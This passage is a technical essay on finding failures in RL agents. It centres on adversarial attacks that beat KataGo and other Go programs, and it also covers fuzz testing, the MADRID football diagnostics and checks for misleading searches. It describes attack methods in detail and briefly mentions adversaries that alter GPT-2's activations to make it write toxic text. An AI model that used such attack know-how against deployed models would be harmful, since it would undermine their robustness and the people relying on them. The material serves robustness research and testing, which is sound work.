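The best-documented case of this problem is in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them.

KataGo is an open-source Go program. Its network has a policy output, which suggests moves, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo combines them with a tree search of possible moves and replies. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program considers before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its value output predicts who wins when both players are KataGo.

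Wang and colleagues trained another network to beat KataGo. Like KataGo, this adversary uses a tree search. Its own network suggests moves for its turns in the search, and KataGo's policy supplies the moves for KataGo's turns. The adversary judges the resulting positions with its own value output, which it learned from the results of its games against KataGo, so it never uses KataGo's estimate of who is winning.

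The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game to the finished version of KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a later version or allowed KataGo more search. An attack that beat the early version didn't work well on later ones.

The first successful adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20 GPU-days on V100 chips, 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while ahead on points. These wins depend on computer scoring rules, under which a few stray stones can stop a player from counting an area as territory. Human players would usually agree to remove those stones, but KataGo had trained and was playing under the computer rules.

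In every one of 250 sampled games, KataGo's value output after its last move gave it more than a 99.5 per cent chance of winning, but it won only 1.2 per cent of the games. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points one move before losing by 86. The adversary's own value output predicted that it would win 98.6 per cent of the games, and it won 98.8 per cent. A similar network could therefore evaluate these positions almost perfectly after training on them.

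A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the rule in place, and it found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Training this adversary took 2,223 chip-days, about 14 per cent of the computing time used to train KataGo.

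The table shows how often this cyclic adversary beat KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way, but the adversary clearly still wins most games. But the adversary is a weak Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server.

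### What KataGo's estimate showed during these games

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent while the adversary prepares its trap, often until one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the estimate passed 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary began setting up a ring of KataGo's stones at move 20 and started to surround it at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily with a move that a person might find after a few months of playing Go.

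Before move 189, a player who saw the danger could still have won, so V⋆ was close to 1. KataGo did not detect the danger, so its true chance of beating this opponent was low. The regret was therefore large, and nearly all of it came from the critic's overestimate, as at bend C. After move 189, no player could have saved the game, so the regret was close to zero even though the high estimate was wrong. A tester looking for avoidable failures needs the earlier positions, where a strong player might have agreed with KataGo's estimate.

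The estimate may be wrong partly because KataGo was trained on games against copies of itself. Another copy would probably overlook the chance to capture the ring, so the estimate could be more accurate in a game between two copies. That accuracy doesn't help a tester who wants to know how KataGo will do against other opponents.

Nothing in the games suggests that searching for low estimates would have led to the ring, since the estimates on the way there were among the highest possible. Wang and colleagues also tried simple tests that did not depend on the estimates, using fixed strategies such as playing around the edge or mirroring the opponent's moves, but none worked well once KataGo had even four visits. People had used KataGo heavily for practice and analysis since 2019, apparently without finding this way to beat it.

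People could copy the attack once the adversary had found it. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, with no computer help, won 14 out of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Without any retraining, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, far more than a beginner should. KataGo's creator says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that nearly every program people could test had the same weakness. A tester who used another Go program's value estimates to check KataGo's would therefore probably get the same wrong answer.

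Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to find weaknesses in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. They trained an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero, also using AlphaZero's policy to predict its moves. According to Wang and colleagues, this adversary won 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when it had 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits is at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

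A Go network's value estimates can be wrong on rare patterns even without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a textbook problem in which Black saves a group by first letting White capture some of its stones. A solver proved that this works. In one position in that sequence, the network's value for White was 0.99, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. The paper suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

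### Does the network register the ring?

An examination of KataGo's network makes it doubtful that its features are the same for a doomed ring and a safe one, as they would have to be for the strict argument to explain its losses. That examination came before *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), and it also casts doubt on the paper's stronger claim that the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes at all.

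Wang and colleagues took positions containing a ring and broke it by changing a stone or two, while keeping the best move and the fate of every group the same and the score almost the same. In two of the resulting pairs of positions, the group was doomed whether or not it formed a ring, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The researchers then compared the numbers inside the network. On one pair, these were similar up to layer 25. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board, and two or three of them differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version trained on cyclic positions, but not when they changed a stone in a ring that was already broken.

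The network's channels differed between rings and broken rings, so the claim that it can't represent the pattern at all is too strong. But the strict argument is about a doomed ring and a safe ring, which this study did not compare directly. In one pair the ring was safe, and the channels differed less. That pair came from a different game, so the smaller difference may reflect the rest of the board rather than the safety of the ring.

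David Wu, KataGo's creator, has a theory of how the network could detect a ring and still confuse the two cases. KataGo's network is mostly convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but on a ring a total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again.

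Suppose the totals for a ring with 3 liberties and a ring with 12 both grow to the highest number the network can use. The features would show that both rings are unusual, but no score based on those features could distinguish the ring that is about to be captured from the other.

Wu also mentions a more familiar rule of thumb in the interview with Go Magic. A group needs enclosed empty points, called eyes, to be safe from capture. An eye is usually false, meaning it gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But two such eyes can be real in a group that forms a loop. People also mistake these eyes for false ones, but they usually stop once somebody explains the exception.

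A direct test would train a small network on KataGo's frozen features to predict which rings are doomed. Ju, Wu and colleagues did this for ladders in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the result depends on stones far away. The researchers used 1,655,000 ladders, half of which ended with the group escaping, and trained only a new output to predict the result.

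The new output was right 59 per cent of the time with a purely convolutional network, and 80 per cent with a network that also had transformer blocks, which can relate any two points on the board directly. The test counted uncertain predictions as wrong, so the convolutional features may hold more information than the 59 per cent score suggests. A poor result also can't prove that the information is missing, because a larger network might be able to extract it. But a good result for rings would show that KataGo's critic misreads features that do differ.

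### Attempts to repair KataGo

More search helps, because the program can look ahead to positions where the danger is plain. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost and went back to the last position in each from which it could still have won. With its original 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen the wrong move in all ten. It chose correctly in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

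An adversary that trains against more search can set deeper traps. In games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the last chance to win came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with 1 million visits, it didn't find the right move even with 1 billion visits.

Another approach is to train the agent on positions from the attack. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from cyclic positions that Wu had picked by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never beat KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 chip-days. It won 47 per cent of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. The adversary's win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent,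 which suggests that it had adapted to one program's mistakes rather than learned to exploit rings in general.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on two later versions of KataGo and found a new weakness. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. Their "gift" adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives up two stones and then can't capture one back because of this rule. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

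The gift attack may be close to the strict case. KataGo's input marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids, so the network receives the information it needs. But Wu found that the network's raw predictions didn't change when the rule did. Either the features don't encode the difference or the final layers don't use it. In both cases, the value estimate is the same whether the trap works or not.

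Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it was facing, but it still lost to new ones. One of these had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo and needed less than 5 per cent as much training as the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

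All the adversaries from the nine rounds attacked rings. They varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it, but these changes make little difference to a human defender. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning how to defend against them in general.

For their last repair, they tested whether convolution caused the weakness by training a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers. The new program played at about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. But the original cyclic adversary, without retraining, won 2.5 per cent of games when the program used 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won most games even when the program used far more.

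The table gives each program's results against an adversary trained to attack it. All four programs used 65,536 visits. The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same experiments.

| Program | Retrained adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

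The table doesn't rank the defences reliably, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The May 2024 version lost more often than the December one even though it had trained on more adversarial positions, probably because its attacker was better. But all four results show that a program can defeat every known attack and still lose to a new one.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect that self-play training is. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to judge rings correctly. Results from Ju and colleagues fit this explanation less well. They trained small networks on a million human games, with no self-play, and started each test game from a position that already contained a ring. The original adversary beat the convolutional network in 70 per cent of these games. Human games also contain few rings, so the shortage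 of examples may matter more than where the games come from. But a small network may lose from such positions just because it is weak.

Adding transformer blocks cut the adversary's success rate to 24 per cent, a large improvement. But Ju and colleagues tested only the original adversary, and most of the defences that Tseng and colleagues broke had also done well against it.

The KataGo project has since released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but does not mention cyclic attacks. In his interview, Wu says that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the known problem positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for anyone to add them all to the training data.

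### Sudden drops in the estimate

A sudden, large drop in KataGo's value estimate is one useful sign of these failures. When the estimate falls from 0.99 to 0.02 in a single move, the temporal-difference error is −0.97. Even a tester who knows nothing about Go could sort thousands of game records by their largest drop and examine the top ones first.

The drop appears only if someone has already led KataGo into the trap. KataGo rarely sets this trap when it plays itself, so self-play records would contain few examples. Games against a trained adversary, or against many different people, would be more useful. KataGo's developers have added cyclic positions that online players discovered.

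Large changes also have other causes, including ordinary mistakes and fights whose outcome really is uncertain. In one game that Wang and colleagues plot, KataGo's estimate swings between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss, while the adversary's estimate changes much more slowly.

The drop in KataGo's value estimate also comes too late to mark the mistake. If the estimate drops one move before the capture, and the last chance to win was six to eight moves before the capture, the tester has to go back another five to seven moves to find a position that KataGo could have saved. Someone then has to work out what KataGo should have played there, and its estimates for those moves don't help.

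In the passing attack there was no drop at all, and only the final score showed that KataGo had lost.

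## Confirming failures and adding an outside adversary

A search based on an agent's value estimates returns a list of suspected failures. Some are false alarms, which careful checking removes. The search also misses some real failures, such as KataGo's misjudgment of doomed rings, and finding those takes evidence that doesn't come from the agent's estimates.

### Checking a suspected failure

The tester can take each candidate through four steps:

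1. Run the agent from that state several times in the reference environment, which is the real system or a trusted simulator.
2. Let another policy or a planner try the same state, to see whether anything does better.
3. Discard the candidate if the state can't occur or the test itself is faulty.
4. Record the agent's estimate next to the return it actually got.

The run that first revealed a failure shouldn't count towards confirming it, because the search selected that run for going badly. If an agent fails 5 per cent of the time from every state, one run from each of 1,000 states will produce about 50 failures, even though the states where it failed are no worse than the rest. New runs from those states would still fail only about 5 per cent of the time.

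Some searches also produce episodes that the agent might never play. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) joins the start of one episode to the end of another at states where the agent's Q-values are similar, then runs the agent again to check that it follows the joined episode and fails.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a crash only if a separately trained policy succeeds from the same starting condition, which shows that the crash was avoidable. This check can miss avoidable crashes, because it excludes any case where both policies crash, even if a better driver would have succeeded. In the driving simulator CARLA, the second policy failed in 2.5 per cent of random trials.

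A planner can do the same job. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) used one that tries out sequences of actions in the simulator. In a grid world with lava, about 6,800 of 10,000 generated tasks had no safe route to the goal. The standard agent failed all of these and none of the others, so counting failures alone would have suggested thousands of weaknesses in an agent that had none. But unlike the agent, the planner can step into the lava, go back and try another route. If the agent can't see the lava, the planner's success doesn't show that the agent could have done better.

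A tester with no better player can sometimes compare the agent with itself. *Gimitest* (2026) looks for cases where an agent solves a task but fails an easier version. For an agent that balances a pole on a cart, the easier version starts with the pole closer to vertical. If the best possible player does at least as well from the easier start, then

regret(easier) ≥ V^π(harder) − V^π(easier)

If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time from the harder start and 40 per cent from the easier one, its regret at the easier start is therefore at least 0.5. The test found over 100 such cases, but it requires somebody to know which version is easier.

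Faulty tests are a particular problem for language-model agents, because the tester has to build a working environment and a program that marks the result. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) required that a reference solution pass each test and that a run taking no action fail it. In 1,451 rounds of building tests, these checks rejected 349, and a reviewing agent rejected 638 that had passed them. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent earn credit without doing the intended work, which would hide failures. In 255 rounds, the marking program enforced a requirement missing from the instructions, which would make a good agent appear to fail.

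The last step, recording the estimates, shows how far the tester can trust the score. At hairpin B, the agent might finish 6 of 20 runs, which matches its estimate of 0.3. At bend C, it might finish 2 of 20 despite an estimate of 0.95. The tester needs to record some states that the search ranked as safe, because a list of only low estimates would miss failures like the one at C.

A confirmed failure may still occur in only one state. Huang and colleagues wrote an explanation of each failure, then built new tasks that kept the suspected cause and changed the setting. For 20 of the 119 explanations they tested, the failure recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks. For 26 it recurred less often, and for 48 it did not recur. The other 25 explanations had fewer than three new tasks. Even three tasks can miss a recurring error, because one that affects 30 per cent of related tasks would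 be absent from all three about a third of the time.

### Judging quick choices with a deeper search

A game-playing program that searches ahead can provide some of the missing evidence itself, because a longer search may show that its quick choice was wrong.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used KataGo with 800 simulations per move to judge Go programs that searched less or not at all. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. A stone counted as meaningless if the judge's estimated chance of winning moved by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. They then looked for two kinds of mistake:

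- The program's estimated chance of winning was roughly right on the original board but wrong by at least 50 points on the altered one.
- The program chose a sound move on the original board but one that cost at least 50 points on the altered one.

The judge could also be misled by the extra stones, especially when it used the same network as the program it was judging. Lan and colleagues therefore gave it a hint, the best move a⋆ from the original board:

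judged value = max( V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a⋆) )

Here s′ is the altered position. The opponent moves next after a⋆, so subtracting from 1 converts the opponent's chance of winning into the player's. If the stones really are meaningless, a⋆ should still be good, and the judge's search can't miss it because the judge evaluates the position after a⋆ has been played.

Running the judge on every altered board would take too long. But if the program is wrong by at least 0.5 on an altered board and the judge's value has moved by at most 0.1, the program's quick estimate for that board must differ from the judge's original value by at least 0.4. Checking this first ruled out more than 99 per cent of the altered boards, and the whole search was usually over 100 times faster than trying everything.

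This search makes good use of the agent's own estimates. It looks for a change where there should be none, so it can find states that the agent overrates as well as those it underrates. But it needs an original position that the agent evaluates correctly.

The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the search found at least one mistake by KataGo by adding up to two stones.

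| KataGo's simulations per move | Wrong estimate of who is winning | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The paper's summary gives 58 per cent as the rate of losing moves at 50 simulations, but its detailed results give that as the rate of wrong estimates. The difference between the two rates is small, at 11 and 13 games. With only one added stone, the search found a losing move in 4 of the 19 games.

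A stronger player didn't always have more reliable estimates. KataGo beats Leela Zero in over 99 per cent of games when both use 800 simulations. But when both used the network alone, the search produced an error of at least 70 points in 94 per cent of games for KataGo and 84 per cent for Leela Zero.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them, and agreed on the rest after discussion. They could also see that the program's move was wrong in every example they checked where it used its network alone, but in only 70 per cent of those where it searched. For the remaining 30 per cent, the evidence that the move was bad comes mainly from the judge.

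A deeper search is only a partly independent judge, because it still uses the network's estimates for the positions it reaches. In some of the cyclic attack positions, KataGo missed the saving move even with a billion visits, so a deeper search would not have detected the mistake.

### Are the positions realistic?

No strong player would waste two moves inside settled territory, so KataGo would rarely encounter these positions in serious play. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a game into them.

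The mistakes also depend partly on the unusual move history that the added stones create. Go networks receive recent moves as well as the current board, and the added stones appear as the latest moves. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the history, the share of games with a losing move fell from 100 to 89 per cent for two added stones and from 84 to 58 per cent for one. Some of the failures therefore occurred because the network gave too much weight to the last move, but many remained after the averaging.

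Research on chess strengthens the objection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes tests of whether the engine Stockfish evaluates related positions, such as mirror images, consistently. The original tests found every kind of inconsistency they were designed to detect. A later study reproduced these results, but found the engine much more consistent with deeper searches, with newer or older versions of the program, and on positions from real games.

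The altered Go boards are unlikely, but they are all legal, and similar ones could arise when people use KataGo to analyse their games, since beginners do waste moves. These failures matter very little to someone who wants to know how often KataGo loses to professionals, but they do matter to someone who relies on its analysis of any legal board. A tester should report them separately from failures in ordinary play.

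### Letting other policies set the standard

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for situations where a strong football agent does worse than weaker ones. The agent, TiZero, controls a team in a simulated 11-a-side match and had trained for 45 days. Their method, MADRID, compares TiZero with 51 reference policies: 48 versions saved during TiZero's training and three simple programs that come with the simulator.

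Each test starts from chosen positions of the ball and 20 players and lasts up to 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match. A goal scores 1 for the attacking side and −1 for the other, and ends the test. MADRID then estimates regret as

V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

If a reference policy scores from a position where TiZero does not score against itself, the estimate is 1. As with any rival policy, the true difference in average results is only a lower bound on the regret.

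The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each starting position to the cell containing the ball. For each cell and reference policy, it stores the position with the highest estimated regret so far. It repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and ball slightly, and keeps the new version if its regret is higher or its cell is empty. Storing one position per cell prevents the search from returning hundreds of versions of the same mistake.

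Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. Random positions gave an average regret slightly below zero, because TiZero was better than the reference policies there. Storing the best random positions in each cell worked about as well as MADRID at first but then fell behind, so MADRID benefited from altering positions it had already found.

A nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in around 90 per cent of the positions MADRID found. The search chose positions for this property, so the figure isn't TiZero's overall failure rate. The examples are more informative. TiZero passed to teammates who were plainly offside, shot from narrow angles, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. It also let a slow-moving opponent get past three defenders.

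The regret estimates are noisy because each averages only four repetitions. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of scoring, whichever policy plays, the true regret is zero, but the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A search that keeps the highest of many estimates will therefore favour those that are high by chance. A tester should rerun the chosen positions with new random seeds before calling them weaknesses.

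Most of the reference policies also come from TiZero's own training, so they may share its blind spots. If none of the 51 policies can exploit a position, the estimated regret for that position stays low. The simple programs play worse, but they are useful because they do things TiZero tends not to do, such as regularly passing to a better-placed teammate.

The positions start from random placements, and some might never arise in a match. But the weaker policy copes with the same positions, so they can't be hopeless.

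### Giving a learned adversary the agent's estimates

A learned adversary can use the agent's estimates without depending on them. For example, in simulated football experiments by Casper and colleagues, adversaries that could read the target's activations needed only 5 million training steps to match the control group's performance at 50 million.

| What the adversary could read | Result against 20 targets |
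|---|---|
| Only the pitch | Control group |
| Value estimate and action probabilities | Better than the control (p = 0.006) |
| Activations of the last layer | Much faster learning and better final play (p = 0.00001) |
| All of these | About as good as the activations alone (p = 0.00002) |

The p-values give the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if reading the network made no difference.

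The activations clearly helped most. The experiment can't show whether the value estimate helps by itself, because no adversary received it alone. It came either with the action probabilities, which reveal what the target is about to do, or with the activations, from which the target computes its value estimate. Testing one adversary with only the value estimate and another with only the action probabilities would settle the question.

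When one side's gain is the other's loss, the adversary's value is roughly the negative of the target's. Access to the target's estimate should therefore give the adversary's critic a useful starting point.

The advantage was smaller in other experiments. Casper and colleagues trained adversaries to make GPT-2, a small language model, write toxic text by altering its activations. Adversaries that could read the activations before altering them learned faster, but those that couldn't had caught up by 150,000 steps. In a simulated running task, training an agent against adversaries that could read its network made it no more robust than training it against adversaries that couldn't.

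### Comparing searches fairly

A comparison between searches should give each the same number of real episodes, counting every episode used to train an adversary, fit a world model or replay candidates. If a tester trains 200 adversaries and reports the best, the episodes of all 200 count. A self-derived search starts with an advantage because the agent's critic is already trained, and it's fair to leave that earlier training out of the count.

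Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers, which are programs that repeatedly vary test inputs to make a system fail. They first ran 1,000 random tests to check that each agent was reasonably reliable, then gave every method 12 hours and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. These are average results for a two-legged walking robot that fell in 1.6 per cent of the initial tests.

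| Method | Tests in 12 hours | Distinct avoidable failures | Failures per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 |
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 |

The ranking depends on whether the methods get equal time or an equal number of tests. MDPFuzz finds the most failures in a given time, while QDFuzz finds the most per test and would be the better choice for a slow simulator or a real robot. Three of the five fuzzers found fewer failures per test than random testing did. Random testing came second on this task and on a simpler one, but fourth in the driving simulator, where tests are slow and there are many more conditions to vary.

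A complicated method can look more useful than it is if the comparison is flawed or leaves out random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found bugs in the original MDPFuzz code, which in one task stored the final states of episodes instead of their starting states. They rewrote the method and gave every search 5,000 tests. A simpler version that didn't measure how unfamiliar each episode was found at least as many failures as the full version in all seven tasks. In a moon-landing task, neither version did better than random testing.

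Results can also vary widely between random seeds. In the driving simulator, MDPFuzz found 291 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 160. In a single run, it could easily have found fewer failures than random testing, which found 157 and varied little.

The number of failures doesn't show how many different problems a search found. MDPFuzz's driving failures fell into two groups of similar behaviour. Random testing found fewer failures, but they fell into about six groups. Kang and colleagues also found very little overlap between the starting conditions that led to failures under different methods. This suggests that combining methods would find more failures, but two runs of the same method might overlap just as little. A tester should measure the overlap between runs of the same method first, and should compare kinds of failure as well as exact starting conditions.

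The most useful way to evaluate a self-derived search is to examine the failures that only other methods find. If a learned adversary finds 40 kinds of failure and the self-derived search finds 30 of them, the critic's estimates for the remaining 10 show whether the critic missed them or the search stopped too soon.

### When a search finds nothing

Finding no failures means more when the tests are random. The highest failure rate p that would still produce n independent successes in a row 5 per cent of the time satisfies

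(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 random episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03 per cent. One failure in those episodes would raise the bound to about 0.047 per cent.

The bound applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. If all 10,000 episodes took place on dry roads, it doesn't limit the crash rate in the rain. An opponent who looks for weaknesses also changes the conditions, so a low failure rate against ordinary players doesn't show that the agent can withstand a cyclic attack.

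A self-derived search gives no such bound. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 states at random from the 1 per cent with the lowest estimates, and the agent succeeds in all of them. Its failure rate within that 1 per cent is probably below 0.03 per cent, but the tester has learned nothing about the other 99 per cent. Importance weights can correct for uneven sampling only if every state has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and here most states cannot be selected.

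Including some random trials restores an upper bound on the failure rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 episodes start from random states and none of those fails, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. This is ten times looser than the bound from 10,000 random episodes, but it leaves 9,000 episodes for the search.

### Signs that a search is misleading

A search may also find nothing because it works badly. Researchers who attack classifiers have often met this problem, since some defences make a network's gradients useless without making the network any safer. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several relations that should hold if a gradient search is working, such as that more steps and larger permitted changes do more damage, and that a search using gradients beats one that doesn't. According to *Stylized Adversarial Defense*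 (2020), an attack that can read the target network is weak if an attack built on another network does more damage.

These checks carry over to agents, and the confirmation records provide some others.

| Sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Random noise does more damage than the search | The search has the wrong objective or follows a useless gradient |
| More steps or larger permitted errors do no more damage | The search is stuck |
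| A search without the critic does much more damage | The critic is hiding failures or pointing the wrong way |
| A new critic trained for the same policy gives a very different list | The list reflects the critic's errors more than the agent's behaviour |
| Most candidates succeed when the tester replays them | The critic underestimates the agent, or the world model shows false failures |
| Random trials reveal failures with high estimates | The score ranks real failures as safe |
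| The agent resists only the kind of search used in its training | It has learned to defeat that search |

The critic-based search on the 2020 Walker2d agent showed the first sign. A tester needs only a few dozen episodes to compare a search against random noise, so they can do this before trusting any of the search's results.

Some of these checks can run automatically. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) developed six measurements that detect when an attack's optimisation has gone wrong, with a fix for each problem. They used these to improve earlier evaluations of more than 15 models.

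Passing the checks doesn't prove that a search is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built a counterexample to a popular checklist of five warning signs. The counterexample's apparent robustness came mainly from unusable gradients, but the checklist didn't reveal this.

A more direct test is to plant a weakness and see whether the search finds it. Mehta and colleagues made faulty agents by removing information from their observations or penalties from their reward. In the lava world, the agent that couldn't detect lava failed about 2,100 of the 3,200 tasks that had a safe route, and their method identified these failures as the agent's errors. The same kind of fault would be a demanding test for a search based on the agent's own value estimates, because a critic trained without information about lava can't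 predict the danger either.
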